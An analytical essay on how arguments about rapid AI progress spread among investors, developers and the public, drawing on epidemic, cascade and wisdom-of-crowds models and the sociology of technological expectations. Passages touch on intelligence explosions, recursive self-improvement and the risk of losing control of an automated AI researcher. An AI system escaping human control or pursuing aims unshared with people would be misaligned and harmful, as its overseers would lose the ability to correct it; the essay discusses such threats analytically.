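# How arguments about rapid AI development spread among funders, developers and the public

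## What the arguments claim and who uses them

A rapid-development argument is one whose main premise is that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving very fast or soon will. For decades such arguments circulated mostly among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and members of online forums. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, they have reached investors, governments and a mass audience.

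People who use these arguments often attach a date. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a short timeline predicts this within a few years. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions differ a good deal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

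The core argument is about sixty years old. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the century ended. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* reached many more readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on the subject in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*,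 asked whether people could control such a machine at all. After ChatGPT's release, the arguments attracted investment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay in 2024 on how soon AGI could arrive and then started an investment fund based on it, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*.

In late 2026 AI can do some work at the limit of human ability. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI is weaker at tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR,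 a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### Five separate claims

Two people who expect "AGI soon" may agree on little else, because the phrase covers at least five claims. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

All arguments about rapid AI development assume that AI is progressing fast. The best-known evidence is METR's graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Williams estimates that this length has recently doubled every three to four months.

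A stronger claim is that AI will soon do AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines that point as when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without AI. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They moved their dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

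In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which can then do further research. Good's explosion depends on this process. It is a further claim that the process ends in superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes moving strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research after reading METR's findings, but only moderately towards the view that an explosion follows. The doubt concerns a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort yields better models. If the computers available for experiments do not grow along with the labour, the extra labour may add less to total research effort.

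In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that researchers find better algorithms at a rate proportional to √(L × C), where L is labour and C is computing power. If C is fixed, finding improvements k times as fast takes k² times the labour. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress at Anthropic requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times after allowing for the easiest ideas running out. The same square root would slow an intelligence explosion, since a hundredfold gain in labour would speed up discovery only tenfold. Cotra nonetheless finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson still considers a computing-power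 bottleneck plausible. METR's figures do not settle the matter, because a twofold speed-up is weak evidence of what would happen at twentyfold.

The claim that jobs and the economy will change abruptly does not depend on superintelligence (a machine cleverer than every human). In February 2026, for example, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. In the scenario, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls 38%, according to Lichtenberg's summary in *The week the AI scare turned real* (2026). The scenario depends on companies adopting the technology very quickly, whereas earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change how people live.

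The final claim is that whoever is first gains a decisive lead. Vinge argued that advances in automation give such a great competitive advantage that a law against them only ensures "that someone else will get them first". But the lead is decisive only if it lasts. Lifland and colleagues, who take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, expect that China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, an American company could be first and keep its lead only briefly.

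### One premise, opposite conclusions

Any practical conclusion drawn from fast AI progress needs a second premise, and people disagree about these second premises. Good wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Lifland and colleagues start from a similar intelligence explosion but call it incredibly urgent to pause AI development or slow it substantially, because they think companies are not on track to make an automated researcher share human aims.

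| Conclusion | Second premise | Who has drawn it |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | Makers of chips, memory and power will profit from the build-out | Aschenbrenner's fund, as Stanciuc reports |
| Build faster | Delay costs more than haste | Good in 1965; today effective accelerationism, an online movement for the fastest possible development |
| Beat China | The first country keeps its advantage | US governments under Biden and Trump, by the AI Now Institute's account |
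| Regulate | Companies will not limit the dangers unless the law makes them | Supporters of California's 2025 law on the most advanced models |
| Pause | Nobody yet knows how to control the resulting systems | Lifland and colleagues |
| Sell shares in threatened firms | AI will do cheaply what those firms charge for | Investors who sold software shares after the Citrini scenario, as Lichtenberg reports |

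So we can infer almost nothing about which side someone is on from the fact that they accept the premise. One investor can even hold two of these positions at once. Faber (2026) reports in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, invested in companies that supply AI's infrastructure and bet against software companies such as Adobe. Both bets went wrong in July 2026, and the fund lost about two thirds of its value. It had reportedly borrowed heavily, at around four to one, so the loss is poor evidence about how fast AI is improving.

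### What people gain by repeating the claims, or denying them

Developers have the most obvious interest in making these arguments. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to developers' sales pitch to investors, and that it makes the whole enterprise look inevitable, since if one company does not reach AGI, another will. But a company that announces a dangerous technology invites regulation, and its statements to investors can create legal liability. Anthropic faced both risks in November 2026 when, as Cotra notes, it wrote in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

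Venture and stock investors gain if more people come to believe that AI will develop rapidly after the investors have bought, and lose if that belief fades before they sell. Philanthropic funders, the largest of which in AI safety is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), have a reason to put AI ahead of other causes and spend soon if timelines are short. If the timelines are wrong, these funders will have spent money that could have gone to other causes.

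Predicting a striking date brings forecasters readers and the attention of officials, but it also risks their reputations if they turn out to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues reported that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's work. Journalists get a big story that is hard to verify before deadline. Officials can cite a race to AGI to justify budgets and export controls or, as the AI Now Institute complains, to excuse leaving present-day AI alone. Governments have also lost money by believing too early. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear of Japan, and the institute says it failed to meet its own goals.

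Members of the public gain little from repeating these arguments beyond the satisfaction of warning their friends, but they do make choices based on them. Albert Edwards, an analyst at the bank Societe Generale, wrote in February that if he were eighteen now, he would skip university and train as an electrician. Teenagers who follow that advice bear the risk themselves.

People who doubt that AI is advancing rapidly can also benefit from their position. When the Citrini scenario unsettled the stock market, several Wall Street firms published rebuttals. These firms earn their money from trading and advising, so they have reason to want calm clients. Lichtenberg also quotes the heads of two AI companies, webAI and Liberate, who doubted that the technology could replace people; both companies sell to businesses whose staff would have to accept the product. The AI Now Institute works on the harms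 of existing AI, which would lose priority if a far larger change were two years away. Critics who write newsletters need readers as much as people who predict rapid progress do. Confident denials can also fail as publicly as confident forecasts. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

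Sceptics also differ in what they deny. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calls current systems impressive but disputes the extrapolation. Naam argues that, at 80% reliability, task lengths projected from METR's graph are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. The trading firm Citadel Securities disputed the economic claim, arguing that shortages of energy and computing power will slow adoption and that demand for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Williams agrees with believers about where AI is heading and doubts only the speed and scale. The fact that someone has a motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and this applies to everyone discussed in the last five paragraphs.

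### From exposure to action

The "spread" of an idea can mean its transmission or its adoption. Transmission is passing a claim from one person or organisation to another, whether or not the claim is true. Adoption is coming to believe the claim or act on it. Together they cover four levels, each with a rough measure.

Exposure means encountering a claim, and it is usually measured in views. An essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which compared February 2026 to the weeks before the pandemic, had 85 million views on X by the end of that month. X counts a view when it displays the post, whether or not anyone finishes reading it, and one person can produce several views.

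Repetition means passing the claim on, and one can measure it by counting mentions or reposts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople have posted METR's graph "to death" on X. Such counts include people who repost a chart to mock it and people who misread it. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* said misreading was common.

Belief is harder to observe, and researchers measure it mainly through surveys. The AI Now Institute reports that in one survey from early 2025, 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The wording matters because someone could give that answer and still expect AGI within five years by another method.

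Market moves show how investors acted, but are only an indirect sign of what they believed. On the Monday after Citrini posted its scenario, the Dow Jones share index fell more than 800 points, or 1.66%. TheStreet Pro named the document as the primary reason for the selling, although it reported that Citrini had said the scenario was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously called it a partial cause. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the episode to a bank run on an unfounded rumour. In a bank run, even a depositor who disbelieves the rumour benefits from withdrawing early if others are about to panic. An investor who thought the scenario absurd could have sold that Monday for the same reason, and that sale would have looked the same as one made by an investor who believed it.

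It can be hard to judge from a claim's spread whether it is true, as METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, shows. A general audience could read the headline finding, that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, the same day in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story. Cotra's analysis followed a day later, and the new forecast from Lifland and colleagues four days after that. Yet METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders who adopted the finding were therefore relying largely on METR's judgement. That trust may be well placed, since METR saw the evidence, but repeating the finding adds nothing to that evidence.

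## Models of how beliefs spread

METR's finding about Anthropic reached a wide audience within days, mostly through people who had not seen the evidence behind it. Claims can also spread among people who believe something only after several friends agree, while some people copy a decision without ever hearing the reasons for it. How a belief spreads determines how much an onlooker can infer about its truth from the number of people who hold it. Economists, sociologists and statisticians have models of each of these processes, most of them much older than the current argument about AI.

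### Stories as epidemics

In 1927 Kermack and McKendrick published a mathematical theory of how diseases spread. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, applied it to the popular stories that people tell about the economy. The model has three groups. Susceptible people (S) have not yet taken up the story, infectives (I) accept it and are telling others, and recovered people (R) have stopped telling it. If each letter stands for a share of the population, the shares change over time as follows:

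dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The contagion rate c measures how readily a newcomer who meets a teller becomes a teller too. The recovery rate r measures how quickly tellers forget the story or lose interest in it. New tellers appear in proportion to S (newcomers) times I (tellers) because the story can spread only when a teller meets a newcomer.

In *Narrative Economics and COVID-19*, a lecture given during the pandemic, Shiller (2020) plotted the case c = 0.28 and r = 0.14, starting with one carrier per million people. If the unit of time is a day, a teller stays interested for about seven days (1/0.14) and at first wins over 0.28 people a day, or two in all. The number of tellers doubles roughly every five days, but takes more than two months to grow from one person in a million to one in a hundred. It peaks at about 15% of people, when half the population has taken up the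 story, because from then on each teller finds fewer than one replacement. By the time the story fades, it has reached about 80% of the population.

The final share reached, z, solves the equation z = 1 − e^(−(c/r)z), where e is about 2.718. It depends only on the ratio of c to r, so doubling both rates makes a story spread twice as fast but doesn't change its reach. A ratio of 1.5 gives a reach of 58% and a ratio of 3 gives 94%, while a story with a ratio below 1 dies out almost immediately. A story that spreads across social media in a week therefore won't necessarily end up with more believers than one that takes decades. Shiller offers mentions of Karl Marx in books, which did not peak until the 1970s, as a possible example of a slow epidemic.

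Because a story can spread quietly for a long time before the public notices it, its cause may by then lie well in the past, and people looking for that cause will tend to find something recent. Matt Shumer's essay of February 2026 drew tens of millions of views, and many readers first met its argument there, but the essay may have come late in the argument's spread.

Several refinements make the model more realistic for ideas. In the 1960s Daley and Kendall proposed that people stop telling a story when they keep meeting others who already know it, because it no longer feels new. In other versions, people who have lost interest can pick the story up again, so it may never disappear. Bartholomew objected in 1982 that people who stop talking about an idea have not necessarily forgotten it. For example, someone who changed careers in 2023 because they expected advanced AI soon, and has since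 stopped mentioning it, counts as recovered in the equations but is still acting on the belief.

Shiller cites work by Bauckhage, who found that a version of the model matched search data on internet memes reasonably well. Those memes were mostly nonsense, such as a picture of a puzzled owl, so outside events were unlikely to affect them. Arguments about AI do respond to outside events, because companies keep releasing models and testers keep publishing results. A graph of mentions alone therefore can't show whether a rise and fall came from people passing an argument to one another or from a single announcement that everyone saw separately. A good fit is also weak evidence of contagion when c and r are chosen after the fact. Shiller concedes that no controlled experiment has shown that changing stories cause economic fluctuations, and that the economy may instead be shaping the stories.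 The model is useful mainly for thinking about how fast and how far arguments spread.

### Beliefs that need several sources

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions from complex ones. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, can spread through contact with one person. In a complex contagion, a person adopts a belief or behavior only after contact with two or more people who have already adopted it.

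In a complex contagion, people adopt a belief only after hearing it from more than one person, so repeated exposure to one source does not help. Suppose a colleague's remark about short timelines has a 5% chance of convincing a listener each time. If the belief spreads as a simple contagion, the probability that ten remarks from that colleague convince the listener is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the listener needs to hear it from two different people, ten remarks from one colleague are not enough.

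Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for more sources before adopting a belief or behaviour. Some actions, such as joining a strike, are worthwhile only if enough others join. A surprising story is more credible when several people tell it, and eccentric behaviour seems more acceptable when several friends do it. Emotions also intensify when people gather. Reposting a graph of AI progress takes almost no effort, so it probably spreads as a simple contagion. Skipping university or moving one's savings because of the same graph is risky and unusual, and most people would want to see others do it first.

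This changes which social networks help a belief to spread. In a 1973 paper, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances carry news further than close friends do, because close friends tend to know the same people. A tie between two otherwise distant groups, which Centola and Macy call a long tie, speeds the spread of anything that people accept from a single source.

A long tie may not help a complex contagion spread. For example, people might stand in a circle where each knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts a belief once two of those contacts have. If two neighbours start with the belief, the next person along knows both of them and adopts it, the person after that then knows two adopters, and the belief spreads round the circle. If a tie to the far side replaces one of these local ties, the person there knows only one adopter and does not adopt the belief.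 The person who lost the local tie may also know only one adopter, so the belief can stall there. To spread between groups, it needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, meaning several overlapping ties between one group and the next.

If this account is right, beliefs about AI that are risky to hold should take hold in close-knit groups long before they reach strangers. This is roughly what happened in the small online forums where people discussed superintelligence for years before ChatGPT. But outsiders may have remained unconvinced simply because the evidence for fast progress was much weaker then.

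The result about long ties is also less secure than it first looked. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion, that long ties speed up spread, when adoption is partly random, as it surely is among real people. A few people then adopt a belief after hearing it from fewer sources than they would normally need. A couple of them at the far end of a long tie are enough to start a new cluster, and the belief then spreads locally. The narrower point still holds that beliefs that are demanding to act on need reinforcement, so audience size is a poor guide to how many people will act.

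Counting sources also ignores whether they are independent. Someone who hears about short timelines from five friends reaches a threshold of five, even if all five read the same newsletter.

### Copying in sequence

People can go badly wrong by copying one another even when each of them reasons perfectly, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people choose in turn between two options, such as investing in an AI company or staying out. Each person has some private evidence and sees earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for the next person to follow the others regardless of their own evidence.

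Suppose private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, buying and staying out are equally likely to be right at the start, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced goes by their own evidence. The steps are then:

1. The first investor follows their own evidence, so the choice reveals it.
2. The second investor makes the same choice if their evidence agrees. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and the second investor goes by their own. Either way, this choice also reveals the evidence behind it.
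3. If the first two chose differently, the third investor is back where the first one started. If they chose alike, the third investor copies them, because even contrary private evidence is outnumbered two to one.
4. The fourth investor knows that the third would have copied regardless and so learns nothing from the third choice. The fourth is in exactly the same position and copies too, as does everyone afterwards.

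The first two investors are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The cascade that forms is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. It has a 99% chance of forming by the tenth investor, and nobody who joins later improves the odds. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people toss a coin when their information is evenly balanced, which makes the second choice less informative. Under that rule the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time.

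If 101 people each have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and they vote without seeing the others' choices, the majority is wrong less than once in 50,000 times. The cascade is only about as accurate as an independent vote among five people, even if a million have joined it. Once people join, their choices no longer depend on their own evidence, so others can't learn that evidence from them.

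A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public evidence can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a public signal weaker than one person's private evidence can do this. They also calculate how much occasional public news helps when private evidence is right 75% of the time. After 1,000 people, the chance of being in the correct cascade is 81% with no public news, 86% with an average of one piece of news along the way, and 98% with an average of ten.

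They cite a possible real case of a cascade from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers were introduced to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, 60% had adopted it. Two years later only 3% were using it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. This collapse resembles the sharp swings in AI shares after the Citrini scenario. But a bank run would look much the same, so the resemblance does not show that a cascade caused the swings.

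When people choose in turn and the best-informed person goes first, the second person copies them, and everyone's choice ends up based on one person's evidence. Everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then use their own judgement and reveal some more evidence. METR is somewhat like that first person when it reports on confidential material, because the more people follow it, the less they reveal about what they would have concluded on their own.

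The model leaves out much of what happens in arguments about AI. Its pessimistic result depends on people seeing each other's choices but not their reasons. When people can see each other's evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes everyone's mind, and much of the AI debate consists of people publishing evidence at length. The result also depends on choices being all or nothing. Bikhchandani and colleagues note a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. A forecaster who publishes a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 reveals more than an investor who either buys or does not. So cascades are most plausible among investors, funders and job seekers, whose decisions are visible but often unexplained. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed almost three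 decades of such theory and reported the same broad pattern of poorly combined information, inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Fifty forecasts of short timelines are not independent if they all rely on the same graph, though a reader may assume they are. The size of that error can be calculated.

Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with the same variance σ² (the average squared size of the error) and no tendency to be too early or too late. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two forecasters. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average of the forecasts then has an error variance of

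σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be just as informative:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Fifty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 50/25.5, or just under two, independent forecasts. Adding forecasters can never raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts.

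| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasts are worth | 50 forecasts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice by reading the forecasts, removes more than four fifths of the value of a panel of fifty. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They add that the value of consulting another dependent source can fall very quickly.

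The relevant correlation, ρ, is between forecasters' errors. If forecasters agree because each has separately found the truth, counting all their forecasts is not double counting. Agreement alone does not show whether this has happened or whether they share the same errors. Estimating ρ directly requires many past forecasts with known outcomes, which do not exist for dates of AGI. In practice, people have to guess ρ from what forecasters read and whom they trust.

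Treating the November 2026 forecasts as independent evidence would partly double count METR's assessment of Anthropic, because Davidson and Lifland et al. both revised their views after reading it. If METR misjudged how fast Anthropic was moving, both revisions are wrong in the same direction. But the forecasters drew different conclusions about an intelligence explosion, so their errors on that question may be less closely related. Sceptics can double count just as easily, for example by treating ten columns that cite the same survey of doubtful AI researchers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

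The formula treats errors as scattered around the truth, so it leaves out any bias that everyone shares. For example, if every forecaster underestimates how long companies take to adopt new technology, averaging more forecasts does not remove the mistake.

### Does talking make groups less accurate?

Contact between forecasters makes their errors more correlated, so combining their forecasts is less informative. That is a reason for them to work alone. But contact also lets them correct one another, and experimenters have long disagreed about which effect is larger.

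Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the pessimistic side, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times, sitting in separate cubicles, and earned money for answers close to the truth. They learned nothing about the others' answers for two questions, saw the group's average after each round for another two, and saw everybody's answers for the last two.

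When students saw each other's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so someone consulting the group would have seen a tight cluster in the wrong place. The students became more confident too, which is perhaps the most worrying finding for public debate, since a listener may treat confidence and agreement as two separate reasons to believe a claim.

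The individual students did get better, however. For any group,

collective error = average individual error − diversity,

where collective error is the squared distance of the group's average from the truth, individual error is the same quantity for each person, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If diversity falls and collective error stays put, average individual error must have fallen. Farrell reanalysed the data in 2011 and confirmed that it had. The title's claim that social influence undermines crowds is therefore true only of the group as a whole. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) records surprise even at the finding for groups, because earlier studies had found that feedback from other people's answers improved accuracy.

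Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the shape of the network explains the difference. They recruited people online and placed them in networks of forty. In some networks, everyone had four contacts. In others, one person was everyone else's only contact. Participants estimated things like the number of candies in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats, then twice saw their contacts' average answer and could revise their own. More accurate answers earned more money. The experiment had 1,360 participants, including control groups that revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

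In the networks without a centre, estimates converged about as strongly as one would expect from the Zurich experiment, with their spread falling from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. But the error of the group's average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62, with decreases in 12 of the 13 trials. Becker's (2018) dissertation of the same title reports that average individual error dropped by 23%, while the control groups' averages did not improve significantly.

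The improvement happened because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, and so pulled the others towards them. This held even after Becker allowed for the fact that accurate people tended to start closer to their contacts' average. The benefit disappears if the people who hold firm are merely the most self-assured and self-assurance has nothing to do with accuracy.

Networks with a randomly chosen person at the centre did not reliably become more accurate on average. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it.

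The shape of the network cannot explain why the Zurich groups did not improve, because their students had no single central person either. Becker argues that the experiment was too small. In simulations based on the published data, a real improvement of the expected size would often have gone undetected in groups of twelve. If Becker is right, the two experiments do not really conflict, because failing to find an improvement does not show that there is none.

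A later reanalysis suggests that avoiding central figures is not always best. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) combined data from four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of those above. They found that the best way to distribute influence depends on the group's first guesses. Equal influence works better when the guesses are spread fairly evenly around a middle value, but unequal influence tends to work better when a few are far too high. This is because a plain average gives every wild guess its full weight, whereas a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one, so their extra influence usually reduces the effect of the wild guesses.

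Forecasts of the year in which AGI arrives probably have this second shape, since they can't fall in the past but some fall centuries ahead. This is weak evidence that AI forecasting needs a dominant figure, because the central people in these experiments got their positions by chance. In public life, people become central by being well informed, but also by being early, famous or entertaining. Almaatouq and colleagues also count how often one structure beats the other but ignore by how much, which gives too little weight to occasional disasters under a badly mistaken leader.

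The tasks in these experiments were also far easier than forecasting AI. Participants saw numbers without arguments, had no reputation or investment at stake, and answered questions that someone had already answered by counting. The experiments do show that a group's estimates can become more alike and more accurate at once, so convergence by itself is not a sign of error. Whether accuracy improves depends on who moves towards whose estimate.

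### Truth is not a variable

Neither the epidemic model nor the model of complex contagion includes whether a belief is accurate. In a complex contagion, adoption depends only on how many contacts have already adopted the belief. The epidemic equations include only shares of the population and the rates of telling (c) and forgetting (r). Shiller writes that the long-run impact of an idea is "not testimony to its correctness" and reflects the ratio c/r when the idea first became popular.

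His main example is the Laffer curve, a diagram used to argue that cutting taxes can raise government revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer reportedly drew it in 1974, and little came of it. In 1978 the journalist Jude Wanniski published a colourful account of Laffer sketching the curve on a napkin over a steak dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. Newspaper mentions then rose sharply and peaked in 1981, although the economics had not changed since 1974. Wanniski had suggested, without any data, that American taxes were already so high that cutting them would raise revenue.

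In the epidemic model, evidence can still affect how a story spreads by changing the two rates, c and r. A claim that listeners can check may convince more of them, which raises c, and people may stop repeating a forecast that visibly fails, which raises r. But a good anecdote can raise c by just as much, and the resulting curve of mentions would be identical. This applies equally to stories that AI is about to transform everything and stories that it has hit a wall.

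We can calculate the 16% chance of error in the cascade model only because the model specifies what private evidence people had before they looked at anyone else. That information is missing for beliefs about AI. Counts of views, reposts and believers record what people did after hearing from others, and a crowd that checked the evidence can produce the same counts as one that copied its first two members.

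## How promises about AI attract funding

Funding can help make a forecast about AI come true. If enough investors accept a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030, their money pays for computers and researchers, and AGI may arrive sooner. Sociologists call this performativity, the power of a statement to change the future it describes. The epidemic and cascade models leave it out, because in them the number of people who hold a belief has no effect on whether it is true. Performativity has limits, since people have also spent fortunes on forecasts that failed.

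### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how shared promises about a technology steer money, work and policy before the technology exists. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, and used the worldwide race for high-definition television as one example. Arie Rip, Nik Brown and others developed the idea. In 2006, Borup, Brown and colleagues published an editorial on the field, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, in a management journal. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that promises matter especially for products not yet on the market, because investors must keep funding them before anyone has shown they are useful.

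Suppose a laboratory tells a government ministry that it can build a machine translator within five years. The ministry opens a funding programme with yearly milestones, and the laboratory uses its grant to hire twenty people. The laboratory now has to deliver a translator to the ministry, and those twenty jobs depend on it. Rival laboratories apply to the same programme and have to promise at least as much. A second government starts its own programme for fear of falling behind. After a few years, officials in both countries say the nation needs machine translation, and anyone who wants to end the funding has to justify it, even though nobody has yet shown that the translator works. Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise describe promises as a means of making a new technology appear necessary.

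For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain from 2017 to 2019. They said hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds, and some tailored their proposals to government funding strategies. The interviews don't measure how much money the exaggeration brought in, but researchers have little reason to invent such an admission.

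Obligations to funders can also lead researchers to narrow their promises. According to Galanos, the people who paid for AI in earlier decades cared little about artificial brains and wanted industrial or military applications. After researchers had exaggerated what they could do in the short term, the field gradually narrowed its aims to suit its funders. So for much of AI's history, the need for money pushed researchers away from general intelligence.

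### Moore's law and the Fifth Generation

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how the observation became a plan. Moore said that such a pattern, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep to the pattern.

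A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, which separate companies make. None of these companies gains much by being ready years before the others. In the 1990s the American industry association took Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so each company knew roughly what the others would have ready and when. Investors and governments could plan by the same schedule.

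The chip industry could keep to the schedule set by Moore's law only while the work was physically possible and customers bought enough of each generation of chips to pay for the next. Anyone could check whether the industry was keeping up by counting the components on a chip. People can't check progress towards AGI this way because they disagree about what to count. Forecasts of narrower quantities, such as the computing power used to train a model, are much more like Moore's law.

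Japan's Fifth Generation project attracted money in a similar way but fell far short of its goals. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme, costing about $400 million, to create artificial intelligence with many processors doing logical reasoning in parallel. Americans feared that Japan would overtake their computer industry. In response, American companies set up a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. When the project ended in 1992, the Japanese engineers had built prototypes with up to a thousand processors that could do some kinds of reasoning very fast, but they had made no breakthrough towards intelligent machines.

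Some of the exaggeration came from Japan's rivals. The *New York Times* reported in 1992 that some American computer scientists said colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more research money from Washington. Researchers can therefore gain from a rival's promise without believing it, if the officials who fund them fear it might be true. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, complained that critics had first called its goals reckless and then blamed it for missing them.

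### Venture capital and "deep hype"

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, many of them not yet profitable. Most of these companies fail or do poorly, so a few successes have to make up for the rest. If a fund divides its money equally among twenty companies and nineteen fail completely, the last one has to grow twentyfold in value for the fund to break even. Funds therefore find a founder with a small chance of transforming the economy more attractive than one with a reliable plan to double a company's value.

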